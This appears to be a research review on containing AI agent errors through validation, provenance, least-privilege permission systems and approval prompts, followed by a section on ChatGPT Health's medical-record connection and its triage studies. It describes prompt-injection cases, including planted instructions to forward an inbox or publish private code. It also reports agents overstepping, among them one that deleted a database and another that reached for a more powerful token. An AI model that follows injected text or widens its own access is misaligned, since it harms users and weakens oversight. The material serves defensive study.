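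### What stops an error from spreading

The best-supported safeguard is to check a value against the document or database it came from before anyone uses it. An even safer design keeps the model from retyping the value.

*Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count* (Hoang, 2026) compares two versions of an AI travel agent at Hoang's company, AwardWise. If a user asks for flights and then types "only afternoon departures", the model in one version has the whole table of flights in its context and writes out a new, shorter table. In the other version, the flights stay in storage and the model writes only a search filter, which ordinary software applies to the original records.

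The version with stored records gave fully correct answers in 92.3% of 339 turns, compared with 45.7% when the model rewrote the table. When the model rewrote the table, accuracy fell from 83% for a table of five flights to 6% for one of 100. The version with stored records made no mistakes in 93 runs of the same test.

A wrong table also became the input for the user's next question, so errors carried over. With stored records, the software started from the original data each time. The model could still write the wrong filter and show the wrong flights, but it could not change their prices.

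These results come from the product's developer, and the main test used Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model. The strict scoring counted a table with one missing flight as completely wrong. When Hoang gave partial credit, the gap narrowed to 98.2% against 82.7%. But he found a similar gap in strict scores with two other model families, and the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro reached only 72% when it rewrote the tables.

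Validation also helps when agents work with facts from the web or from one another. Yang and colleagues found that telling agents to verify results made them less likely to repeat false ones from each of the three tools, with little loss of accuracy when the results were correct. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, looked for the best place to add evidence in six multi-agent workflows. They ran the same questions with and without a planted error and compared each agent's input and output to find the weakest point. Retrieving evidence there raised accuracy by 19 percentage points on average and used 16% more tokens. They compared this with no retrieval at all, so some of the gain may have come from the extra evidence itself rather than its placement.

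With staged commits, an agent prepares its changes as a draft, and software applies them to the real records only after they pass checks. Databases have long done something similar for bank transfers, where the system either debits one account and credits the other or does neither. At the furniture maker, the monthly charge would stay in a draft until software compared it with the contract, so it would never reach the payment program.

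There is little direct evidence for staged commits in agents. The closest comes from *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), a system that keeps a list of verified progress and unfinished requirements. In one example, an agent had to document a spreadsheet's errors before making any repairs. A standard agent made the changes too early and scored 0.45, while the new system waited until it had the evidence and scored 0.87. The system's developers chose this example, and it tests only part of what a staged commit does.

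Being able to undo changes limits the damage from errors that get past the checks. Railway's 48-hour window for reversing deletions is long enough to recover a missing database like the one at PocketOS, but it would not help with a wrong supplier record that nobody notices until April. Changes are also harder to undo once other systems have used the wrong value. Restoring the supplier record would not recover the extra payments, and the company would need a separate way to reverse each later action.

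To find those actions, the company needs provenance marks, which record that an agent wrote an entry, what source it used and which later entries depend on it. An employee who found that the maintenance charge was wrong could then look up every payment and forecast based on it.

This history is hard to reconstruct afterwards. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) tested methods for tracing failures in multi-agent systems. In one setting, the methods identified the responsible agent 52% to 69% of the time, but the exact step only 23% to 38%.

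Xie and colleagues tested software that tracks where each claim came from and intervenes when an error begins to spread. It prevented the planted error from taking hold in at least 89% of runs. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much provenance marks would achieve alone, because the software both tracked claims and acted on them. The marks also have to be copied along with the claim. If the forecasting agent copies "2,400 euros per month" into a report without the link to the invoice, the next reader can't tell that an agent wrote the figure or check it against the source.

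## How far can an agent's access be cut down while it stays useful?

Provenance marks and undo windows limit the damage after an agent has done something wrong. Narrower access can prevent the wrong action, because an agent can't delete a database with a read-only token. But any permission a company removes may be one that the next task requires.

Even ordinary software rarely follows the principle of least privilege. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites one vendor's analysis of cloud systems, which found that accounts used only 1% of their permissions. It also cites a study of 447,000 GitHub workflows (automated jobs such as building and testing code), which found that 99.8% had more access than they needed. A workflow runs much the same steps every time, so its owner could at least have worked out the right permissions.

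### Permissions for a task nobody has spelled out

An agent's owner can't work out in advance which permissions a task will need, as the GitLab example in the first section showed. Even the user's request may not contain enough information. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. At first, the agent needs permission only to find that email. But in it, Alice asks for a summary of the user's recent emails to be posted on Slack, so the agent then has to read the inbox, look up a Slack name and post a message.

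One of the recent messages contains an injected instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Following it would also require one more permission, and it reaches the agent the same way Alice's list does. A system that refuses all new permissions would block both the theft and the summary.

Ji and colleagues treat an action as privilege escalation if it falls outside the minimal set needed for a request, but they concede that this set is often unknown beforehand. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that there may also be more than one minimal set. For example, an agent could find out when a meeting starts from the user's calendar or from the invitation in her inbox. Neither permission includes the other, so which one counts as smaller depends on whether she would rather keep her calendar or her email private.

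### Five levels of least privilege

Surapani and colleagues distinguish five levels at which a company can narrow an agent's access. In the invented examples below, a customer asks a shop's support agent about a delivery and then wants a refund for a broken lamp.

| What the company narrows | Example |
|---|---|
| Which tools the agent can see | While the customer is asking about a delivery, the agent sees the order lookup but not the refund tool |
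| Which call it may make now | The refund tool works only after an employee has registered the return |
| Which arguments the call may contain | The agent can refund only the lamp's order, up to 35 dollars |
| How much data comes back | The order lookup returns the delivery date, but not the customer's card details |
| What a sub-agent receives | A sub-agent that translates the customer's message gets the message and no tools |

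Many developers get only the first level without extra work. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) examined three popular toolkits for building agents: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three limited which tools an agent had, but none checked by default whether the agent was authorized to make each call with its specific arguments. A support agent with a refund tool could refund any order unless the developer added such a check.

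The second level depends on withdrawing permissions as well as granting them. *Lingering Authority* (2026) presents PORTICO, a system that lends a coding agent an extra permission for one part of a job. When that part ends, PORTICO removes the permission from the agent's options and rejects any attempt to reuse it.

For sub-agents, *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, which sets an upper limit on permissions for the whole task before the agent reads any files or tool results, so text planted in a file cannot influence that limit. When the main agent delegates part of the work, it proposes permissions for the sub-agent, and these must fall within that limit.

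Limits on arguments work badly for agents that operate a website by clicking, because an instruction to click a point on the screen doesn't show whether it will open a message or delete it. Christodorescu and colleagues discuss ceLLMate, a system that instead checks the requests the browser sends to the website, which do show the difference.

### How software can work out the limits

Progent uses a language model to write the rules and ordinary software to enforce them. The model first reads the user's request and lists the calls the agent may make, with conditions on their arguments. In the example with Alice's email, the first list contains only a search for that sender and subject. The software blocks every call the list doesn't cover.

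After a tool returns a result, the model can propose a new list of permissions. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, compares it with the old list. If the new list only removes permissions, it takes effect at once. For example, when the agent finds that the user's Slack name is "alice", its permission to post on Slack is narrowed to posting to alice. If the new list adds anything, Progent requires approval. A model misled by the injected text can therefore propose permission to forward the inbox, but it won't get that permission without approval.

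In the developers' own tests with GPT-4o, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another benchmark, ASB. With Claude Sonnet 4, which was more resistant to begin with, the rate fell from 6.8% to 0.5%. Shi and colleagues report that agents completed about as many tasks as before, with a marginal loss for some models.

The tests behind these results automatically approved every request for more access, to imitate a careless user. The approval step therefore blocked nothing, and the low rates depended on a language model that seldom proposed a harmful permission. No attack succeeded in a separate test with human review, but Shi and colleagues assumed that the reviewer had strong security awareness and would reject a malicious address.

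A cruder defence used a model to decide which tools the task needed and removed the others, but did not restrict the arguments passed to the tools it kept. Agents using it completed fewer tasks than those using Progent, and more attacks got through. If a task needs the email tool, this defence must either remove it, which makes the task impossible, or keep it and allow messages to anyone. Finer restrictions can therefore make an agent both safer and more useful, at least on these tasks.

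*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and that hostile text in a tool's result could loosen those rules. The paper discusses an earlier version of Progent than the May 2026 version described here. The approval requirement prevents the rules from being loosened silently, but the outcome then depends on the person who approves the changes.

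Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, avoid using a language model to choose permissions. MiniScope starts from the OAuth scopes that services such as Gmail already publish and records which operations each scope allows. The agent submits its planned calls, and a solver looks for the set of scopes that covers them at the lowest total cost:

minimise Σ cost(v) · x_v, with every planned call covered

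Here x_v is 1 if the agent gets scope v and 0 if it doesn't. A scope's weight is the number of operations it allows. Suppose a plan needs a calendar's name and its list of events. One scope allows 1 operation and covers the name, another allows 4 and covers the events, and a third allows 20 and covers both. The solver picks the first two, for a total weight of 5.

MiniScope then asks the user to allow these scopes once, for the session or always, or to refuse them. It keeps the user's real credentials away from the agent and checks every call. However, by default it weights all operations equally, so a scope with two destructive operations counts as smaller than one with ten harmless ones. Developers can substitute a different measure.

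Scopes are also coarser than Progent's rules. In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, a user asks her agent to reply to an email that contains a planted instruction to delete it afterwards. The agent's new plan includes sending and deleting, so MiniScope asks her for full access to Gmail. Her refusal prevents the deletion but also stops the agent from sending the reply.

Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope with invented requests for ten real services. It added 1% to 6% to the running time, according to the paper's abstract. The solver also found six real connectors that had more access than they needed. The evaluation covered the size of the permissions, the delay and the number of confirmations, so it gives no reduction in attacks to compare with Progent's and no count of lost tasks.

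Two other designs narrow access by tool and by operation. *AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) checks an agent's tools before deployment, then shows the agent only the ones it needs for each step. PAuth, which Surapani and colleagues include in their review, aims to authorize the specific operation that a task implies. For example, an agent could have permission to send Bob 100 dollars but not to make other transfers.

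Stricter separation can prevent an agent from completing many tasks. Ji and colleagues compared their own system with IsolateGPT, which puts each tool in a separate compartment under its own model. IsolateGPT's task success rate dropped by up to 34%, and in tasks with several tools it wrongly flagged up to 20% of legitimate cases. The comparison comes from the developers of a competing system, but it shows that a restricted agent won't necessarily complete about as many tasks as before.

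Software repositories may be a harder test than any of these, because their documentation often contains commands that the agent should run, so a planted command doesn't stand out. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (November 2026) notes that nobody has tested how well such runtime checks work in repositories.

### Too narrow or too broad

There is little good evidence on how often permissions estimated from a request are wrong. Zhu and colleagues compared their solver with language models that chose the permissions themselves. Commercial models reached 70% to 83% of what the paper calls optimality, and open-source models reached 20% to 34%. Readers can't tell from this single score whether the wrong permissions were too narrow or too broad.

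*Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) cites a study in which leading models left out permissions that a task needed and granted others that were sensitive or unused. A more cautious model would not solve this problem, because it could still omit a necessary permission and grant an unnecessary one in the same task.

When an agent's permissions are too narrow, its task fails, so somebody notices and widens them. Permissions that are too broad probably stay in place, because they cause no trouble until there is an accident or attack. A company that corrects only the mistakes it notices will therefore give its agents more and more access.

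*SkillScope* (2026) found excess access in 6,590 of 68,312 published skills, or about 10%. A skill is a package of instructions and code that an agent loads for a particular kind of work. The study counted skills rather than individual requests, but its result suggests that excess access is common in practice.

*Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) finds excess permissions by experiment. The software removes one permission, reruns the coding task and tests the result. If the task still succeeds, it didn't need that permission. This works well for a job that recurs every night, but a different request may need a permission that was useless in the test, and few people would wait for a dozen trial runs each time they ask an agent to answer an email.

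### Elastic least privilege

Parkinson and colleagues proposed in October 2026 that any extra access an agent gets should use up part of a limited budget. They call this elastic least privilege. The agent starts with a small set of permissions and temporarily borrows others. Before it chooses a tool, it sees how much of the budget each extra permission would use.

Their main example is a coding assistant connected to GitHub. A user asks it to summarise the open issues in one repository, which requires two read-only tools. If she has connected it with a broad, older type of token, it has about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, and it can use them in every repository she can access. A narrower token would have prevented the GitHub MCP attack described earlier. But her next request might be to fix a failing build, which requires permission to change code.

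Permission to read has a weight of 1, permission to write 3, and permission to administer (change settings or decide who may do what) 9. A multiplier rises as the session approaches a forbidden combination, which here is untrusted text, sensitive data and a way to send data out or change something outside.

| Parts of the combination already present | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| One | 1.5 |
| Two | 3 |
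| All three | The software refuses the request |

The multiplier is 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the share of the combination that the session has reached. If the session has reached one of three parts, the multiplier is 1/(1 − 1/3) = 1.5. Excluding a surcharge for repeated requests, the cost per minute is the multiplier times the sum of the weights.

To fix the build, the agent first needs to read the code in a public repository. Strangers can write issues there, so the session already contains untrusted text, and reading uses 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units per minute. Adding write permission introduces a second part of the combination, so the two permissions together use (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units per minute.

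An agent can save units by starting with read access for six minutes, adding write access for another six, and giving up both when the fix is done. This uses 93 units, including the surcharge. Requesting both permissions for 20 minutes at the start would have used 240 units and left the agent with write access for more than three times as long.

In the attack version, an issue contains an instruction to collect the user's private code and publish it. The agent borrows access to one private repository per minute. When it tries to open a pull request (a proposed code change), the software blocks it because the request would be publicly visible, which would complete the forbidden combination. After eight repositories, the agent doesn't have enough budget left to borrow a ninth. The budget soon runs out, and the agent loses access to all eight.

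Blocking the public write prevented the leak, while the budget only limited how many private repositories the agent could read and for how long. Even after the agent gives up that access, private code may still be in its context, so the software keeps blocking public writes until the session ends. This also stops a user from having the agent move her own private code into a public repository, unless she approves an exception.

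Parkinson and colleagues describe the proposal as untested in practice. They chose the numbers to illustrate the model and ran a short simulation. Its guarantees hold only if every route to the data goes through the software and someone has labelled the tools correctly. If a tool can send data out but its label doesn't record this, the software could allow the forbidden combination.

Limiting each agent's access may not be enough when several work together. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) describes an agent that can't open sensitive data but can approve another agent's access to it. Someone reviewing each agent's permissions separately might approve both. Parisel proposes mapping which agents can influence one another, but supports this with theory and an illustrative example, not a test in a company.

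### Do models restrain themselves?

All these limits would matter less if a model chose the narrowest sufficient tool. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) used a benchmark called ToolPrivBench to test whether models do this. Each of its 544 simulated scenarios has three narrow tools and three broad ones, and any of the six can complete the task. For a calendar question, for example, the agent might choose between a tool that reads only the calendar and one that also opens emails and files.

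The benchmark also makes narrow tools fail temporarily, for example with a connection error. A model fails the test if, within five turns, it uses a broad tool before trying all the narrow ones. Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for the small model Qwen3-8B, but below 10% for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. In health care scenarios, it ranged from 1.5% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet to 64.6% for Qwen3-8B.

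The better models often switched to broader tools after a temporary error, when they should have tried again. GPT-5.2 chose a broad tool immediately in only 5 scenarios, but switched to one in another 48 after one or two narrow tools had failed. Similarly, the agent at PocketOS found a more powerful token after running into a credential mismatch.

These rates come from scenarios designed to tempt the models, so they don't show how often agents overreach in ordinary work. The models also had permission to use all six tools. A company that noticed the problem could remove the broad ones.

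Agents may choose tools with more access than they need partly because tool descriptions don't make clear how much access each tool gives. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, added this information to the descriptions and ran the same 544 scenarios on eight models. The added information reduced the use of unnecessarily broad tools by up to 19.3 percentage points, while irrelevant information in the same format had no such effect. On most models, however, the main change was that agents tried a larger number of narrow tools before moving to a broad one.

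The information worked better when combined with an instruction to use the least privilege. In the best case, the share of scenarios that a model completed without a broad tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%, a large improvement that still leaves almost half of the scenarios. The experiment made costs visible but did not enforce a budget, so it supports only part of the elastic proposal.

Training can also help. Yang, Bu and colleagues report that extra training on these choices substantially reduced unnecessary use of broad tools without much loss of general ability. General safety training didn't reliably carry over. But even a careful model needs outside limits. Claude 4.6 Sonnet was the most restrained of the 11 models in their benchmark, yet it used a broad tool in 7.1% of the infrastructure scenarios.

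### Can a person approve each action?

If neither software nor the model can reliably determine what a task needs, the product can ask the user. Products differ in how often they ask. In their December 2025 paper, Zhu and colleagues report that Claude asked before every call to a custom MCP server, while OpenAI's coding agent Codex asked only about riskier actions such as network access. Connectors for services such as Gmail asked once, during setup.

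Critics of frequent prompts often mention that users approve 93% of them. Parkinson and colleagues trace this figure to a post by John Hughes on Anthropic's engineering blog, dated 25 March 2026, about the coding agent Claude Code. The figure is Anthropic's own and covers one product, used mostly for software work.

Careful and careless users could both produce the 93% approval rate. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and 70 of them are bad. A perfectly careful user refuses those 70 and approves the other 93%. A user who approves 93% at random, without reading the prompts, lets through about 65 of the 70 bad requests.

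To tell whether the 93% approval rate reflects approval fatigue or a coding agent that mostly asks for sensible things, a researcher would need to know how many of the bad requests each user approved. One way to find out is to plant some harmful requests among ordinary ones. Parkinson and colleagues suggest user studies that measure how often people approve malicious requests and how long they take to decide. Until someone runs such a study, both explanations remain plausible.

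Asking the user to approve every call would still take too much time. In the Anthropic sample from the first section, about 0.8% of tool calls appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent that makes 1,000 calls would produce 1,000 prompts if it asked about every call and about eight if it asked only about those that appear irreversible. If a user spends 20 seconds on each prompt, the eight would take less than three minutes. The 1,000 would take more than five and a half hours, and hardly anyone would use an agent that needed that much attention.

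But a policy that covers only irreversible actions can miss some of the failures described earlier.

| Action | Approve everything | Approve only irreversible actions |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting the volume at PocketOS | Asks | Asks, if the software knows that the command is destructive |
| Running `prisma migrate diff` on a live database | Asks, but the command sounds harmless | Probably doesn't ask |
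| Saving a quarterly charge as monthly | Asks, among many routine entries | Doesn't ask, because an employee can correct the record |
| Emailing private data to a stranger | Asks | Asks |

Even the prompts in the middle column might not have helped. A user who sees "2,400 euros per month" has to open the contract to notice the mistake, while software can check the amount against the contract every time. The user is better placed than software to judge whether she wants to send a particular email to a particular person.

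Requiring approval for irreversible actions therefore seems the better starting point. The software should also ask for approval when an agent requests access beyond its current limits, and when private data is about to leave the system. This need not produce many prompts. In Progent's AgentDojo test, only 6% of the changes to the rules required approval. But MiniScope's simulation of three months of Gmail use had a confirmation rate of 18% to 60%, depending on the type of user, which could become tiresome. Neither result measures fatigue, because the users were simulated.

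Another model could review the actions instead. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports that Anthropic's classifier reduces prompts but missed about nine (17%) of 52 selected overeager actions. The classifier may be a useful filter for routine work, but that miss rate is high for actions that nobody can undo.

The wording of a prompt also matters, especially if the agent writes it. An agent under a stranger's influence could write that it needs "a few more files to finish the summary". Parkinson and colleagues want the software that controls access to write the explanation from its own records. In their GitHub attack, this software would combine the remaining requests into a single prompt, showing the owner that an agent summarising public issues had requested access to 22 private repositories.

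## What happens when patients connect their medical records to a chatbot?

ChatGPT users in the United States can connect their medical records to the chatbot, and permission prompts are one control on what it does with them. Without this connection, a patient who wants help with a blood test has to copy the result into the chat. OpenAI first offered the connection to a small group in January 2026 and began to open it to adult US users in July. *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI's July announcement, reports that more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT health questions every week, but not how many had connected a record.

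Anthropic announced similar record connections for Claude in January 2026, and Microsoft announced Copilot Health in March as a separate space for health data. OpenAI's product also began as a separate space, but the company ended the separation after six months.

### From the hospital's portal to the chat

Suppose Elena has high cholesterol and wants to know whether her latest result is better than last year's. In ChatGPT's Health tab, she searches for her hospital, signs in to its patient portal and agrees to share her records. An intermediary called b.well, which runs a network of US health data, gives OpenAI access to her hospital records. OpenAI then stores a synced copy of her lab results, visit summaries and medical history. When Elena asks about her cholesterol, ChatGPT can compare the two results.

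ChatGPT can't change anything in the hospital's record, according to OpenAI's help page *Health in ChatGPT*. If Elena tells it that she has stopped taking a medicine, it can update only the health profile it keeps for her. This rules out the most direct kind of damage, where an agent writes something false into a patient's medical record. The main remaining risks are that her data reaches the wrong person and that ChatGPT gives her bad advice.

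### From a separate space to any conversation

In January, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) described a health space with its own chats, files and memories, which are notes that ChatGPT saves from conversations to personalise later ones. When answering a health question, ChatGPT could use information from ordinary chats, such as a recent house move, but ordinary chats could not use anything from the health space.

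Since July, ChatGPT can use connected health data in any conversation if the user permits it. OpenAI explains that more than 70% of early users' health-related conversations took place outside the dedicated space. Someone planning meals, for instance, might want ChatGPT to remember a food allergy without switching to another part of the app.

The 70% figure is good evidence that the separate space was inconvenient, but weaker evidence that users wanted their records available everywhere. Some of these conversations may not have needed records, and some people may have deliberately kept a question out of the health space. OpenAI also planned in January to suggest that users move to the space whenever they raised a health question elsewhere, so either the suggestion didn't work well or many users ignored it.

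| | January 2026 | July 2026 | Since September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where ChatGPT can use connected records | Only in the health space | In any conversation | In any conversation |
| Default permission | Automatic use within the space | Ask before each use | "Allow low-risk actions", for new connections |
| Memories from health conversations | Stay in the space | Can affect other chats | Can affect other chats |

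The change makes the product more useful, but it weakens the separation between health data and everything else. Suppose Elena asks for help with a job application, and her records mention an old episode of depression. Under the January design, the chat would have had no access to those records. Now ChatGPT may use them when they are "relevant", and presumably the model itself determines what is relevant. If it wrongly treats the depression as relevant and Elena doesn't notice, her letter to an employer could mention it.

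Users who want more separation can still get some. People who used the January version keep their old chats and files in a project with the old barriers, and anyone can create a project whose memories stay inside it. But the separation was automatic in January, and now users have to know about these options and set them up.

### What the controls do

In July, ChatGPT asked by default before it used connected records to personalise an answer. The user could allow this once or choose "always allow", which turned off the prompts. Someone who chats about her health every day has an obvious reason to choose "always allow", especially if she gets tired of approving each request.

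In September, OpenAI changed the default permission for new health connections to the user's general setting for plugins, the add-ons that connect ChatGPT to other services. The setting has four levels: "Always ask", "Allow read actions", "Allow low-risk actions" and "Allow all actions", which carries a warning of elevated risk. Users who have never changed it get "Allow low-risk actions". This is more permissive than "Allow read actions", so ChatGPT can apparently read their records without asking first. They can still switch to "Always ask", but many people never change the default.

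ChatGPT can now also use connected data when the user hasn't asked a question, for example to send an update when a new record arrives. The July launch was for adults only, but the current help page describes a setting that lets parents turn off the feature for a linked teenager's account.

A user can disconnect her hospital at any time, and OpenAI then deletes the synced data from its systems within 30 days. Her old chats, including what ChatGPT wrote about her, stay until she deletes them. ChatGPT does not create memories directly from the synced records, but it can create them from a conversation about those records. If she discusses a diagnosis with ChatGPT and then disconnects her hospital, the diagnosis could remain in both the chat and a memory. She can avoid new memories by using a temporary chat or turning memory off.

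The most important control against prompt injection is a check before ChatGPT takes an action in another plugin that could disclose health information. OpenAI gives the example of a user who wants to send her running partner a training plan based on data from Apple Health, the iPhone's health app. Safeguards check that the sharing matches what she asked for, and ChatGPT may ask her to confirm some sensitive actions.

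This check has to cover more and more products. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, users could connect iCloud mail and calendars from 27 October 2026, and US users on free plans could already connect bank accounts. If Elena asks ChatGPT to read her inbox and her records to prepare for an appointment, her private data and any emails from strangers are in the same context. If another plugin can also send messages, a leak becomes possible. The January design would have kept her records out of an ordinary chat about her inbox, whatever an email contained.

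OpenAI tests the check with simulated attacks but doesn't report how often they succeed. It also doesn't say whether a model or fixed rules compare the action with the user's request.

### Why HIPAA usually stops applying

In the United States, HIPAA applies to particular organisations, mainly health providers, insurers and their contractors. Elena's hospital has to follow it. When she sends a copy of her records to an app she has chosen, HIPAA generally doesn't cover that copy, because the app's maker got it from her and isn't acting as the hospital's contractor. The hospital's original remains protected. Many patients probably assume that the law protects their medical data wherever it goes.

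A company that handles patient data for a hospital signs a Business Associate Agreement, the contract that makes it responsible under HIPAA. OpenAI offers no such agreement for Health in ChatGPT, which it does not intend for clinical use. It sells hospitals and clinicians separate products that support HIPAA compliance. A lab result held by OpenAI can therefore have different legal protection depending on whether a doctor or the patient shared it.

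Elena still has some protection. OpenAI has published promises about her data, and consumer-protection law generally forbids a company to deceive its customers about how it handles their data. OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice*, updated on 29 June 2026, also says that some of the information may fall under health-privacy laws in Washington state and Nevada, which cover consumer health data outside HIPAA. A user in a state without a similar law depends more heavily on the company's promises.

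OpenAI promises not to sell the data. It also promises not to use connected records, or conversations that draw on them, to target advertisements or train its main models. The help page says this holds whatever the user's training setting, while the privacy notice says only "by default". The notice also allows a limited number of staff and service providers to see health data for work on model safety, unless the user has opted out. OpenAI may disclose data to meet a legal obligation or as part of a business transaction, and it can update the notice.

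In Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate*, Andrew Crawford of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, warns that the United States has no general privacy law and that each company sets its own rules for health data, so poor policies can put sensitive information in danger. OpenAI emphasises that users choose what to connect and when ChatGPT may use it. Both points can be true, because a user may control what she shares but have little control over the rules that apply afterwards.

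Axios warns that litigants or government agencies could also obtain health chats through a subpoena, which is especially worrying for patients who seek abortions or gender-affirming care. In a copyright case against OpenAI, news organisations gained access to millions of ChatGPT logs, including temporary chats that OpenAI was supposed to delete after 30 days. A court may therefore override a company's promise to delete data. Hospitals sometimes have to hand over records too, but a connected account creates a second copy, along with chats that may include things a patient never told her doctor.

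OpenAI left the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Switzerland and the UK out of the January release, and the current version is available only in the United States. Axios attributes the January exclusion to local rules that require extra compliance measures. EU and UK data-protection law treats health data as a special category and applies to app companies as well as hospitals, so it doesn't leave the same gap as HIPAA. A company needs a specific legal ground to process such data, often the person's explicit consent. People in these countries can still paste a test result into an ordinary chat, but they can't use OpenAI's connection to US hospitals.

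### How well did ChatGPT Health judge emergencies?

The best-known independent test came from the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested how well the January product judged how urgently patients needed care, which is known as triage. They wrote 30 scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and medical history and one that added findings such as lab results. They collected 960 answers by varying the patient's race and sex, whether there was an obstacle to care such as a lack of insurance, and whether someone had, for example, told the patient not to worry.

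Each answer had to give one of four levels of urgency. Three doctors had set the correct levels in advance, using clinical guidelines. For half of the cases, they accepted two neighbouring levels. The table covers the other half, which had only one correct level.

| Correct advice | Number of written cases | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 7.0% |
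| See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 10 | 23.1% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 4 | 51.6% |

Many news reports focused on the last row, where ChatGPT Health wrongly told patients to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours in 33 of 64 answers (51.6%). Those 64 answers came from only four written cases about two conditions, severe asthma attacks and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In an additional test of strokes, severe allergic reactions and two other classic emergencies, ChatGPT Health made no such error in 128 answers. The 51.6% therefore doesn't estimate how often it misses emergencies in general.

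In cases with two acceptable levels of urgency, reassurance from friends or family raised the share of recommendations that changed from 3.3% to 13.3%. About half of the changes were towards less urgent care, though most stayed within the range the doctors considered acceptable. The study found no significant effect of race or sex, but it was too small to rule out an important one.

It also found that a banner linking to a suicide crisis line appeared unpredictably. It appeared in only 4 of 14 written cases about suicidal thoughts, and more reliably for a patient who had not thought of a method than for patients who had. This is a more serious failure than recommending a debatable level of urgency, because a user in crisis cannot know whether the banner will appear.

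### Did the format of the test cause the errors?

The Mount Sinai prompt made ChatGPT Health choose a letter from A to D and did not let it ask a question first. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, object that people don't use a chatbot this way. They changed the format and ran the study's 60 basic cases on six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5.4.

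With the original prompt, the models' advice was not urgent enough in 17% of answers to the four emergency cases. When the same cases were worded like a patient's own message and the models could answer freely, the figure rose to 50%. When the models had to answer the patient's message with a single letter, the figure was 21%.

The 50% is less alarming than it sounds, because every one of these free answers told the patient to get care the same day. Many added a condition, such as going to the emergency department if a blood-sugar reading was high. The judges, which were also language models, had to convert this advice into a letter and chose the one for "within 24 to 48 hours". A real patient could have checked her blood sugar and replied with the result.

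Fraile Navarro and colleagues also compare their results with ChatGPT Health's own answers to the basic version of the four emergencies. It got one of the four wrong, but that probably understates its error rate. When the asthma patient gave only his symptoms, ChatGPT Health sent him to the emergency department in just one of 16 variants, which happened to be the basic one.

Doctors also disagreed about this patient. The three Mount Sinai doctors thought he clearly had to go to the emergency department, but a doctor who reviewed a sample of the new answers did not. If we leave out asthma, 5 of the remaining 32 emergency answers were wrong, or about 16%, which is much lower than 52% but still high for conditions that can kill.

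The criticism of the headline figure is sound, because the figure depends heavily on the format and on one disputed case. But it doesn't show that ChatGPT Health is safe. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested models through the developers' interfaces rather than in ChatGPT Health itself, so they could not test its crisis banner. They also withdrew a broader claim, made in an earlier version of their paper, that natural conversation restores performance.

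### Have later models done better?

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health from 9 to 11 January 2026, when it ran on a version of GPT-5 mini. OpenAI has since replaced that model several times. In its July announcement, the company claims that newer models are better at recognising when a patient needs urgent care, and that every GPT-5.6 model scored higher than GPT-5.5 on HealthBench Professional, a test OpenAI developed itself. The announcement does not mention the Mount Sinai study.

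No one appears to have published a repeat of the full study on the current product. The closest evidence comes from tests of newer models on other cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* found that ChatGPT-5.5 gave advice that was not urgent enough for 4 of 50 high-risk respiratory questions, compared with 8 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 for Grok 4.1. ChatGPT's result looks better than the January result for asthma, but the questions were different, so it doesn't establish how much ChatGPT has improved.

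Users can't rely on a chatbot's stated confidence to spot its mistakes. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports 23 answers that underestimated a psychiatric emergency, all of which the chatbots gave with high confidence. The chatbots expressed high confidence in about 96% of all rated answers, so the ratings were almost no help in telling right answers from wrong ones.

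### Do connected records improve the answers?

The argument for connecting records is that ChatGPT can give better advice if it knows more about the patient. This is plausible, but none of these tests connected a real record. The closest evidence is the Mount Sinai comparison of cases with and without lab results and other findings.

With the findings, ChatGPT Health's share of correct answers rose from 54.6% to 77.9%. Most of the improvement was for patients who could safely stay at home. The share of these patients it sent to a doctor unnecessarily fell from 95.3% to 34.4%. For example, it told a man with a mild sore throat to stay at home when the findings included a negative strep test.

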